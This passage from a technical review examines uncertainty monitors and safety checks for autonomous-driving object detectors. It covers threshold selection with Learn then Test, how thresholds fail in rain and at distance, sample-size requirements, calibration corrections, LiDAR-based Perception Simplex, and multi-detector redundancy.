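| Fuzzy rules | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0% |

None of the monitors clearly beats chance. The decision tree has a lead of seven points in the first test, but the random monitor's lead is at least as large. Only about 0.5% of the images, or roughly a dozen, were hazardous misses, so the figures in the last column are very uncertain.

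The fuzzy monitor caught no hazardous miss, although the paper concludes that it raises safety without reducing availability. It caused few needless interventions because it rarely intervened. The researchers attribute the low gain to the detector already operating in conditions where it is reliable, but about 40% of the remaining images contained a missed object. A more likely explanation is that weather and brightness describe the whole scene, while a miss usually depends on one object, such as a car half hidden behind a van. The uncertainty wrapper had the same difficulty with single images.

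The hazard label also covers cases that fall short of a real hazard. By the paper's calculation, the tracker keeps an object through nine consecutive missed detections, and it would take five more to cause a crash with a stopped car.

### Warning before a simulated car leaves the road

KITTI, BDD100K and nuImages contain recordings from moving cars, but the uncertainty estimates were computed afterwards, so these tests can't show whether a warning would come early enough. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, examined warning timing in the Udacity driving simulator. Their car used DAVE-2, a network that turns each camera image directly into a steering angle, without an object detector. The uncertainty was the variance of that angle across dropout passes or ensemble members.

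The network had learned to drive in sunshine. To cause failures, the researchers ran three sets of drives: one in extreme weather and darkness, one in milder rain, fog and snow, and one in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks. The car left the road 265 times in all. To set the monitor's threshold, the researchers fitted a curve to the uncertainty values from sunny drives and picked the level that only a small, chosen share of ordinary driving would exceed.

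The study compared the two methods with SelfOracle, which measures how unusual an image is, and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the network's attention. The first three columns show averages over the three sets of drives.

| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 s ahead | Failures predicted 3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct | Correct alarms, extreme weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 96% | 100% |
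| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 84% | 78% | 42% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 83% | 37% | 22% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 64% | 60% | 72% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 82% | 24% | 19% |

At the simulator's constant 30 mph, the car travels 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier work in the same simulator found sufficient to prevent a failure. The car didn't react to the warnings in this experiment, so the results don't show how many failures it would have avoided by reacting.

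According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few members. That fits the ensemble of 50 better than the ensemble of five, which gave more false alarms than correct alarms in the extreme-weather set. Still, the ensemble of five took only 2.5 milliseconds per image and was faster and more accurate than dropout.

Ensembles did better here than in the YOLO11 comparison, and much of the difference comes from the tasks. A steering network outputs an angle without a confidence score, so the ensemble had no built-in estimate to outperform. The monitor's task was also easier. In a snowstorm at night, every image is unlike the training data, and the ensemble members can disagree for seconds before the car leaves the road, whereas a detector's monitor has to find the one wrong box among ten correct ones in the same image.

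False alarms would be a bigger problem on real roads, where failures are rarer. For the ensembles, Grewal and colleagues chose a threshold that ordinary driving should exceed in one window out of 1,000. With one-second windows, that means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A car that would leave the road once in 1,000 hours would have about 3,600 false alarms for each true alarm.

Grewal and colleagues left tests on physical vehicles and on systems with separate perception and planning for future work. Driving models have since grown far beyond DAVE-2. In the 2026 experiment by Yu and colleagues with one of these newer models, an alarm for unusual camera images, similar in purpose to SelfOracle, missed most of the unsafe trajectories.

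## Whether an uncertainty threshold still works in rain, at distance and on other roads

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues set and tested each of their thresholds on images from the same dataset. Within minutes, a car can encounter conditions missing from such a dataset, such as a shower or an unfamiliar kind of road. Nobody labels the car's detections in those conditions, so the monitor keeps using the threshold engineers chose beforehand.

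Patel and Jung tested whether an uncertainty threshold set under one condition still works unchanged under another, using ensembles of four LiDAR networks. In rain, uncertainty separated wrong detections from correct ones about as well as in clear weather, but the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%.

### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers faults such as a camera that stops sending images. Hazards that arise without a fault, because a function's specification or performance falls short, are the subject of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An example is a detector that runs as its developers built it but reports a car in the wrong lane in heavy rain.

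Under ISO 21448, a carmaker specifies acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. Engineers can derive performance targets for single components from these criteria, for example that at most 1% of the detections a monitor accepts are wrong. The carmaker also evaluates known and unknown scenarios, looks for triggering conditions, and has to evaluate how the system responds to them. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance, possibly rain, that sets off a system reaction that contributes to a hazard. But according to Patel and Jung, the standard's example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment and leaves open what holds in another.

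ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in series-production road vehicles. Patel and Jung report that if an AI system meets its safety requirements for only some of the possible inputs, the document requires developers to identify this and report it to those who build the surrounding system. A supplier who promises at most 1% wrong detections must therefore know in which weather and at which distances the promise holds.

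### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

Patel and Jung set their thresholds using the method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which applies to any trained model with an adjustable setting. The method uses labelled data to find settings that keep an error rate below a limit α with a chosen probability, here 95%. It requires no assumption about how the model works, but the labelled examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the data the model is later used on.

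The error rate here is the false acceptance proportion, the share of accepted detections that are wrong. Patel and Jung calculate it for each frame (one LiDAR scan) and then average over frames. A frame with four accepted detections, one of them wrong, counts as 25%, and a frame with no accepted detections counts as 0%.

For each candidate threshold, the software computes a p-value, which is small if such a low error rate would be unlikely with a true rate above the limit. With n frames and an observed average r below α, one valid p-value is

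p = exp(−n × [r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))]).

Learn then Test uses the smaller of this value and a second one based on the binomial distribution. A candidate passes if its p-value is at most 0.05. An invented example has 400 frames and a limit of 10%.

| Uncertainty threshold | Average share of wrong detections | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4% | below 0.0001 | passes |
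| 0.15 | 6% | about 0.01 | passes |
| 0.20 | 8% | about 0.3 | fails, and the search stops |
| 0.25 | 6% | about 0.01 | never tested |

The software selects 0.15, the last candidate before the first failure. The candidate 0.20 fails even though its observed rate of 8% is below the 10% limit, because a sample of 400 frames could easily have a rate of 8% when the true rate is slightly above 10%.

Testing 100 candidate thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The simplest remedy would be to require a p-value of at most 0.0005 from each. If the software instead tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes. The probability of that is at most 5%, however long the list is.

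The last row of the table can occur because a higher threshold doesn't always let through a larger share of errors. If a frame's only accepted detection is wrong, 100% of its accepted detections are errors. A higher threshold that also accepts a correct detection lowers that share to 50%. Earlier methods of this kind required the error rate to move in one direction as the setting changes, and Angelopoulos and colleagues removed that requirement.

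### Moving the threshold to another condition

Patel and Jung trained one ensemble on KITTI and another on nuScenes, and looked only at cars. They compared four pairs of conditions:

- near and far distance on KITTI, with the boundary at about 35 metres
- near and far distance on nuScenes, with the boundary at about 21 metres
- clear weather and rain on nuScenes, by day only
- nuScenes and KITTI, each with its own ensemble

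The distance boundary is the median distance of the detections. Within each dataset, Patel and Jung used a tenth of the frames to set the boundary and the list of candidate thresholds. They split the rest equally between selecting a threshold and testing it, and repeated the random division five times.

The test gives a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion under the new condition. If the limit is 10%, an interval from 4 to 8% means the target holds under that condition, which Patel and Jung call "applicable". An interval from 13 to 21% means it fails ("not applicable"), and one from 7 to 14% is inconclusive ("not determined"). The test requires a threshold that passed under the first condition.

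This happened for two of the three target limits, 0.1% and 0.01%. The study therefore has results for the third target, 1%, and for 5% and 10%, which Patel and Jung had added as exploratory limits. Eight transfers, two uncertainty indicators, three limits and five divisions give 240 outcomes. When each frame counted as an independent sample, 168 of these outcomes were conclusive.

At the 10% limit, thresholds set at near distance failed at far distance, and thresholds set in clear weather failed in rain. Each failure occurred on at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator. Thresholds set at far distance always held at near distance, and those set in rain always held in clear weather. At the 1% limit, the spatial indicator's threshold failed on all five divisions when transferred from nuScenes to KITTI, and no other transfer failed on all five. Thresholds also failed after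 two changes of distance, on one division in one case and three in the other, but never after a change of weather.

Thresholds for the stricter 1% limit held mostly because they accepted so few detections, so they may look more robust than they are. A frame with no accepted detections counts as 0%, which means that a monitor that rejects nearly everything meets any limit. The thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and the one for the spatial indicator kept almost none when moved from KITTI to nuScenes.

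The transfer caused only a small part of this loss. Thresholds that Patel and Jung selected directly under the new condition had a median retention of at most 33%, so a 1% limit discarded nearly as many correct detections even without a change of condition. Retention also doesn't count the cars that the ensemble missed. Its detections matched 86% of the labelled cars on KITTI but only 40% on nuScenes, so keeping 29% of the correct detections on nuScenes would leave the planner with about 12% of the labelled cars.

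### Four changes that can break a threshold

Patel and Jung distinguish four changes in the detections that can raise the false acceptance proportion above its limit. Only one of them affects AUROC, the measure of separation.

| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Wrong among all detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
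| Clear weather to rain | existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

AUROC falls when uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones less well, as happened at far distance on both datasets. A distant car returns few laser points, so the networks may disagree about its box even when the detection is correct. The uncertainty of correct detections then overlaps more with that of wrong ones.

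Wrong detections also become more common, which on KITTI probably did more damage than the weaker separation. Suppose a threshold accepts nine correct detections for every wrong one at near distance. At far distance, the ratio of wrong to correct detections is about six times as high. If the threshold still accepted the same fraction of each kind, 41% of the accepted detections would be wrong, even with no loss of separation.

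The same arithmetic accounts for much of the failure in rain. The threshold accepted nearly the same fractions of correct and wrong detections as in clear weather. But wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections, which increases the ratio of wrong to correct by a factor of about 1.5. That increase would raise the share of accepted detections that were wrong from 12% in clear weather to 17% in rain, which matches what Patel and Jung measured.

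The average over frames rose more steeply than this, from 9 to 17%, because of a third change, in how the wrong detections were spread over the frames. For example, two frames might have ten accepted detections between them, one of which is wrong. If the wrong one shares a frame with eight correct ones, the shares of wrong detections in the two frames are 11% and 0%, which average about 6%. If it is alone in its frame, the shares are 100% and 0%, which average 50%. The overall share is 10% in both cases. The spread matters on the road because a false car on an otherwise empty street may be the only thing the planner reacts to.

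The fourth change is that the whole uncertainty scale shifts. The median spatial uncertainty of correct detections was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold of 0.15 would reject most correct detections on nuScenes and accept most of them on KITTI. Patel and Jung selected a threshold on nuScenes for the 10% limit. It accepted 8% of the wrong detections there but exceeded the limit on KITTI, where it accepted about 25%, even though the indicator separated correct from wrong detections far better on KITTI.

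A new threshold can compensate for a shift in the scale of the uncertainty scores. If the scores separate correct from wrong detections less well, or if there are more wrong detections, a new threshold can compensate only by rejecting more of the correct ones.

### Counting frames or recorded sequences

All of these verdicts assume that frames are independent samples, but they aren't. nuScenes consists of scenes about 20 seconds long, with a labelled frame every half second, so a mistake in the first frame will probably recur in many of the next 39. ISO/PAS 8800 lists it as a lack of independence when one frame is in the training data and the next, nearly identical frame is in the test data.

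Patel and Jung therefore repeated the evaluation with each recorded sequence as one sample. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes were then conclusive, and in all five a threshold held on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10%. No transfer was shown to fail, and no threshold could be confirmed to hold at the 1% limit.

The second evaluation does not change the measured rates, but it shows that they come from too few separate scenes to support a conclusion. Each rain test included only 9 to 12 scenes. The method is also rather strict, since it reduces each scene's 40 frames to one average and ignores how similar the averages of different scenes are.

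An intermediate check split the data by whole sequences but still counted individual frames. The transfers that had consistently failed before failed again on at least four of the five splits, so near-identical frames on both sides of a split don't explain the failures. Counting frames still overstates how much evidence there is.

### How much data each condition needs

The bound for error-free data, which gave the uncertainty wrapper its lowest estimates, also determines the minimum size of such a test. To show at an error probability δ that a rate is below α, the engineers need at least

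n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent samples, none of which contains a false acceptance. Selecting a threshold uses δ = 5%. Testing it uses 2.5%, because the two ends of the confidence interval share the 5%.

| Limit on wrong detections | Samples to select the threshold | Samples to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 3.7 million |

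These sample counts apply to each condition separately, and they rise if all the accepted detections in even one sample are wrong. Selecting a threshold for the 1% limit then takes about 570 samples instead of 299.

The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, 24 of them in daytime rain, and KITTI's has 45 drives. For a 1% limit in rain, the engineers would need 299 + 368 = 667 rainy sequences. At 20 seconds each, that is less than four hours of recording. But the sequences have to be independent, and scenes cut from one continuous drive share the vehicle, the day and the weather. The engineers would therefore need to record on hundreds of separate occasions, with different streets, traffic and showers.

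If only 16% of scenes were rainy, as in the nuScenes validation data, testers would have to record about 4,200 scenes to get 667 rainy ones. They can instead record whenever it rains. Patel and Jung point out that this distorts the average over all weather but doesn't affect a test for rain alone.

Requiring more certainty adds far fewer samples than requiring a lower limit. If a safety argument relies on ten conditions at once, the 5% must be divided among them, which raises the number of samples from 299 to 528. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of samples by ten.

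In the platooning simulation by Groß and colleagues, the acceptable uncertainty without a supervising driver was one in a million. Applying that limit to wrong detections would require about 6.7 million independent sequences per condition to select and test a threshold, with no false acceptances. At 20 seconds each, that is about 37,000 hours of labelled driving. Counting errors can hardly show that a detector meets such a limit, so the safety argument would need other support, such as a second sensor whose errors can be shown to be independent of the first's.

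### What could change the result

On KITTI, one threshold set at near distance accepted 1,536 wrong detections that lay within the camera image and had almost no overlap with any labelled object. Patel and Jung did not measure how many of these were unlabelled cars. Annotators overlook distant cars more easily, so missing labels could exaggerate the failure at far distance. The matching rule may also exaggerate it, because it requires an IoU of 0.5. The nuScenes benchmark instead compares the distance between box centres and would count some of these boxes as correct.

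The detectors were also weaker than those a carmaker would use. On nuScenes, Patel and Jung trained the networks for about half the usual time. They kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.1, which helps explain why a third of the detections were wrong even in clear weather. A better detector with a stricter operating threshold would probably retain more at the 1% limit, though it is unclear how much more. The dependence between frames would remain.

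The 24 rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so the study doesn't show that rain caused the failures in them. The nuScenes rain label covers both drizzle and downpours, and both falling rain and wet roads. The study gives no confidence interval for the small increase in AUROC, so the increase isn't evidence that separation improved.

The transfer between nuScenes and KITTI is weakest as evidence about driving on other roads, because the detector changed along with the location and the sensor. It is closer to a software update than to driving the same car in another country. A carmaker that retrains a network and keeps the old threshold could see the same shift in scale, even if the new network is better in every respect.

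### Correcting the estimate for unfamiliar objects

According to Patel and Jung, when a target is not met under some condition, the supplier can set a separate threshold for that condition, and the carmaker can exclude the condition from the operational design domain or add a safeguard in tracking, sensor fusion or planning. Another approach is to correct the uncertainty estimate so that a given value means the same thing under all conditions.

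A monitor that accepted only detections with an estimated error chance of 1% or less would keep the share of errors among them within 1% in both rain and sunshine if the estimates were accurate in both. Ordinary recalibration can't ensure that accuracy because it applies the same correction to a clear view and a snowstorm. Beemelmanns and colleagues make the correction depend on how familiar the object is.

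Their detectors belong to the DETR family, and each object query is a vector of 256 numbers. After training, the researchers collect the queries that led to correct detections and fit a density model to them. At runtime, the software computes how densely these training queries lie around each new query. A low density means that the network encoded few training objects in a similar way.

In the simplest version, the density adjusts the constant used in temperature scaling:

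T_new = T × (1 + γ tanh(s·z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the density differs from its average, and s is a learned factor. With γ = 0.2, the constant can change by at most 20%, which prevents an extreme density from distorting the score. Another version adds the density to the confidence score with a learned weight and then applies isotonic regression, the rising step curve described earlier. Two detections with equal scores can then end up with different probabilities, so this version might improve separation as well as calibration.

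Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on nuScenes and on copies of it with artificial defects such as snow, fog, darkness and missing laser beams. They also calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The table gives the calibration error (D-ECE) in percentage points, with separate corrections for each class.

| | No correction | Isotonic regression | With density |
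|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, original data | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, artificial defects | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| LiDAR, original data | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| LiDAR, artificial defects | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

Ordinary isotonic regression provides most of the improvement, even on the damaged data. The paper describes standard recalibration on that data as close to no recalibration, which fits the versions that apply one correction to all classes but not the versions in the table that correct each class separately. Density helps clearly in Singapore but only slightly on the damaged data.

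The averages also hide cases in which density increased the error. In fog, the error rose from 5.9 to 6.9 for the camera and from 6.4 to 7.0 for LiDAR, possibly because fog can make an object ambiguous without making its query look unusual. In snow, the LiDAR error rose from 7.4 to 9.0. In darkness, however, the camera's error fell from 8.4 to 6.5.

The stated margins for a box's position improved more, at least for LiDAR. On the damaged data, the average gap between their stated and actual coverage fell from 5.3 to 4.0 points for LiDAR and from 3.8 to 3.5 points for the camera.

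Computing the density takes 9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, or 0.6 with a simpler model that does almost as well.

The remaining error of about 7 points is large compared with a 1% limit. It is an average over all scores, so the error could be smaller for the most confident detections, which matter most for a monitor. But the study reports neither AUROC nor the share of wrong detections that a fixed threshold accepts, so it is unknown whether density would have fixed any of the thresholds that Patel and Jung transferred to rain.

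### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues leave the camera detector YOLOv8x unchanged and choose a confidence threshold for each kind of weather. They set the thresholds so that the detector should miss, on average, at most 20% of the objects in an image.

The method, conformal risk control, is related to conformal prediction. For each kind of weather, the software takes the highest confidence threshold at which the average share of missed objects on n labelled images satisfies

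(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 0.20.

The added 1 represents an imaginary extra image in which the detector misses everything. The average missed share across 128 foggy images may be at most 19.4%. The guarantee is weaker than Learn then Test's because it limits only the expected missed share for new images from the same weather, averaged over possible calibration sets.

On DAWN, a set of real traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. The share missed in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather missed between 18.8 and 19.4% of objects in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

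Thresholds did far worse at night. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of the objects in night images. Separate thresholds met the guarantee by bringing that share back within 20%, but they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, and no planner could drive with a hundred false objects in view. The LiDAR thresholds made a similar trade, meeting the 1% limit by rejecting most of the correct detections.

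The detector never found 11 to 18% of the objects, however low the threshold, so no threshold could have met a stricter limit of 10% misses.

The car must also identify the current weather. Each detected box comes with a distance, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably tell fog from other conditions. If the car classifies fog as clear weather, it uses the wrong threshold and the guarantee no longer applies. Patel and Jung consider a common threshold that must pass under every condition, so it needs no weather signal. For near and far distance, such a threshold never failed their test, but it retained fewer correct detections at near distance than a threshold set specifically for near distance.

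Taylor and colleagues combined both kinds of error into a weighted total, in which a fixed number of false alarms counted as much as one missed object. Using separate thresholds for different weather brought no gain, as the total was 98 to 103% of the total with a single threshold. Adjusting the threshold to the weather mostly traded false alarms for missed objects, or the reverse.

Taylor and colleagues therefore propose estimating the probability that each box is real from the detector's class probabilities, its internal features and the surrounding boxes. They fitted this model to 21,831 BDD100K images, and its calibration error on other BDD100K images was only 0.11 percentage points. In DAWN's fog images, however, boxes with an estimated probability of about 9% were real 17% of the time. A designer who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed object would set the cut-off at about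 9%, so in fog the software would drop some boxes that this designer would want to keep. Taylor and colleagues plan to recalibrate the model for each kind of weather, which again requires labelled images from each. They have yet to carry out their main evaluation.

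## Missed and unfamiliar objects

A detector's uncertainty covers only the objects it reports. The detector outputs nothing for a 50 speed limit sign hidden by a branch, or for a pedestrian in dark clothes beside an unlit road if the pedestrian's score stays below the operating threshold. In both cases the monitor receives the same input as on an empty road. Designs that replace a doubtful value don't help because there is no value to replace.

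A stricter uncertainty threshold increases the number of real objects missing from the planner's input. Suppose 100 pedestrians stand near the road at night and the detector finds 80. With a retention of 95%, the monitor passes 76 of them to the planner. If engineers tighten the threshold to stop more false detections and retention falls to 70%, it passes only 56. The planner now lacks 44 pedestrians, 24 of whom the detector had found. The monitor has a box for each of those 24, so it can still react to them, for example by slowing the car, but it has no boxes for the 20 the detector missed.

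*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control that have public investigation reports. One is the Tempe crash. In the other three, the software did not detect the lorry, trailer or crash barrier in the vehicle's path, though that doesn't prove the missed detection caused the crash.

The number on the sign is hidden behind the branch and doesn't appear in the image at all, so the car needs another source for it. The pedestrian may be faintly visible, in which case a second model could notice her. A laser scanner can also detect her in the dark.

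### Predicting from the image that someone is missing

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a monitor to estimate whether the detector has missed a person anywhere in the image. The image goes through the detector, YOLOv8l, and through DINO, a general-purpose network trained on unlabelled images. The monitor condenses DINO's output into a vector of 64 numbers. It condenses the detector's internal activations into a second vector of the same length, drawing partly on DINO's output. It then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

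A training image counts as safe if the detector found every person in it, and as unsafe otherwise. Training turns the two vectors towards each other for safe images and apart for unsafe ones. In use, the monitor accepts an image only if the cosine of the angle between the vectors exceeds 0.843. Two random vectors of this length usually have a cosine between about -0.13 and 0.13, so an image that produced meaningless vectors would trigger a warning.

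The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor rejects 5% of safe images, then measured what share of the people in the accepted images the detector found. For comparison, they tested monitors that flag unfamiliar images. One of these, the nearest-neighbour check, measures how far the detector's features for a new image lie from those of similar training images.

| Share of people found in accepted images | Everyday photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unfamiliar image types |
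|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour check | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On everyday photographs, the monitor cuts the share of missed people from 35.7% to 15.5%. In bad weather, it removes only about a sixth of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results give 34.2%. Most of those image types, such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos, matter little on the road, so the bad-weather results are more relevant. None of the tests used a driving dataset.

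The all-or-nothing label could also be a problem in towns. If the detector has a 64.3% chance of finding each person, independently of the others, it finds all ten people on a busy pavement in only about one of every 80 images. A perfect monitor would then reject nearly every image of that pavement. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may be too coarse and suggest predicting the number or location of the missed people instead. At present the warning covers the whole image, so a planner could use it to slow down but not to decide where to leave more room. Running DINO also adds considerable computation, and the researchers have not yet measured the delay.

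### A laser-based check with a provable range

Perception Simplex compares the neural network's detections with those of a classical algorithm whose limits engineers can derive mathematically. The algorithm, Depth Clustering, uses a LiDAR sensor with several lasers stacked vertically. For each direction, it starts at the lowest laser point, which it assumes lies on the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line between neighbouring points. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the algorithm treats the upper point as part of an obstacle.

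The proof for an upright obstacle is short. Suppose two beams hit it. The line from the last road point to the lower hit has some slope α, and the line between the two hits has a slope of 90°. The two changes in slope are α and 90° − α. They add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, well above the threshold. Any upright obstacle tall enough to catch two beams therefore stands out from the road. Farther away the beams are more widely spaced, so the minimum height rises with distance, and a straight line of the form

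height ≥ a × distance + b

gives a safe bound. Bansal and colleagues extend the derivation to sloping surfaces, gaps under a vehicle, hills and measurement noise.

The bound determines how fast the car may drive. If D is the distance available for stopping, A the braking deceleration and L the computing delay, the highest safe speed is

v = √((A·L)² + 2·A·D) − A·L.

In the simulated set-up, with A = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 s, this speed was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The sensor's range was 100 metres, but the back of a saloon car, taken as 0.75 metres high, was guaranteed to stand out only within those 21 metres.

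Weather reduces the range further. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated sensor would reach 10 metres in haze, which allows a speed of about 44 km/h, and 1 metre in dense fog. Its lowest beam meets the road 3.9 metres ahead, so in dense fog the algorithm would have no road point to start from and the guarantee would no longer hold.

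The check covers whether something is there, how far away it is and which line on the road the car must not cross. It does not classify objects, because a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. It therefore can't read the sign behind the branch, but it could detect the pedestrian at night. But the guarantee against collision applies only to obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the lane.

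Bansal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on real Waymo recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. The automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, which left no misses. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the researchers' own judgement of the disputed cases, and 16 scenes provide few independent samples.

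### What the full stop costs

When the laser check finds a dangerous obstacle that the network missed, Perception Simplex brakes the car to a stop and suspends the trip until the fault clears. In simulation, this was as effective as braking from the start, provided the car stayed below the speed limit derived in the paper. However, the check doesn't account for lanes, so it can stop the car for a nearby object that the car would have passed safely.

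*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) lets the two layers exchange information. The safety layer can send the missed obstacle to the planner and ask for a new trajectory, and it brakes only if that trajectory also fails the safety check. It can also use the neural network's lane detection, so that the car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only eases off the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything farther away.

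The researchers tested the use of lane information in the CARLA simulator, running each design ten times with a parked obstacle that the network was assumed to have missed.

| | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: trips completed | Mean time of completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
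| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Neither protected car completed a trip when the obstacle was in its lane. In a separate test with another simulator, nuPlan, the car received the obstacle's position and could replan, and it completed 29 of 39 runs. No system has yet combined both changes. All obstacles were stationary, all sensors worked, and the CARLA runs took place in clear daylight.

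Lane information also gives the safety layer a new way to fail. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same for the missed obstacle when nothing checks it, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe action is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
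- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with lane information
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.92. Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails. Their proof also requires that the safety layer not use any output that the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then disable both.

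They treat lane detection as independent because neither function uses the other's output. But in their experiment, one end-to-end model produced both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare or darkness could cause errors in both at once, and the added risk depends on how often that happens.

### Several detectors in parallel

A car can also run several neural detectors on the same image and react when any of them finds a pedestrian. If two detectors each missed 10% of pedestrians independently, together they would miss only 1%. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how far real detectors fall short of this ideal, using 2,000 images per camera from one town in CARLA.

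Coverage here is the average share of objects in an image that at least one detector gets right. False detections count as objects too, so a false detection by one detector is covered if another does not make it. The last column below shows what coverage would be if errors were independent and every detector were as good as the first.

| Number of different detectors | Measured coverage | Coverage with independent errors |
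|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.962 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.9997 |

Five real detectors thus covered slightly less than two independent ones would have. The choice of detectors matters more than their number. Pairs of YOLO detectors reached about 0.85, while FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, reached 0.929. SSD was the least accurate of the five detectors in the table, but its errors overlapped less with those of FCOS. Running one YOLO model on five cameras placed up to 60 centimetres either side of the centre gave 0.903.

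Coverage is an upper limit, because the car has no way to determine which detector is right. It needs a voting rule, such as keeping every detection, keeping those made by at least half the detectors, or keeping only unanimous ones. With five detectors, these rules gave an mAP of 0.563, 0.559 and 0.410 respectively, all below the 0.588 of the best single detector, RetinaNet. The best result in this series was 0.609, from four detectors and the at-least-half rule. Keeping every detection is the natural way to reduce missed objects, but it also keeps every detector's false alarms.

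A monitor could instead leave the output unchanged and treat disagreement between detectors as a warning. It would react to the faint pedestrian if one detector found her, but not to the hidden sign, which every camera-based detector misses for the same reason.

### Maps and earlier images as a second source for signs

A digital map can reveal a missed sign because it shows where signs should be. If the map lists a 50 sign at the next bend and the detector finds none, either the detector missed the sign or the sign is no longer there. The second explanation becomes more likely as the detector improves. For example, if 2% of the signs on the map are gone and the detector misses 5% of those still standing, then out of 1,000 listed signs, 20 are gone and 49 are missed. The sign is still there in 71% of the cases where the detector finds nothing. If the detector misses only 1% of standing signs,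 it misses about 10, and the sign is still there in only a third of such cases.

A conflict between two numbers, such as 70 from the camera and 100 from the map, is harder to resolve. The sign's position relative to the car's lane, the age of the map entry and other roadworks signs would help more than further images of the sign, since a sign for the exit lane shows 70 in every image. Until the software resolves the conflict, the disagreement is a useful indicator of uncertainty, because maps and cameras mostly fail for different reasons. The main exception is a new temporary sign hidden behind a branch. The camera misses it and the map doesn't contain it, so the two sources appear to agree on the old limit.

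Earlier images help only if the detector has already found the object at least once. If it detects a sign in three images and then loses it while the car is still approaching, the tracker can predict where the sign should be and treat its absence as a probable miss. The same applies to a pedestrian who disappears between two street lamps. But the tracker cannot predict the position of an object that the detector never found. If a branch hides a speed limit sign during the whole approach, only the map or a repeated sign farther on can supply the limit.

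### Objects unlike the training data

Unfamiliar objects are a separate problem from ordinary misses. A detector trained without images of overturned lorries may output nothing for one, or it may assign the lorry to a known class with a high score, because training does not force scores down for objects absent from the training images.

Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, showed this with a simple classifier for handwritten digits. They trained it on upright digits and then rotated the test images in 5° steps up to 90°. Its performance fell by more than 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. An uncertainty estimate from 20 dropout passes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the errors, compared with 0.84 for confidence.

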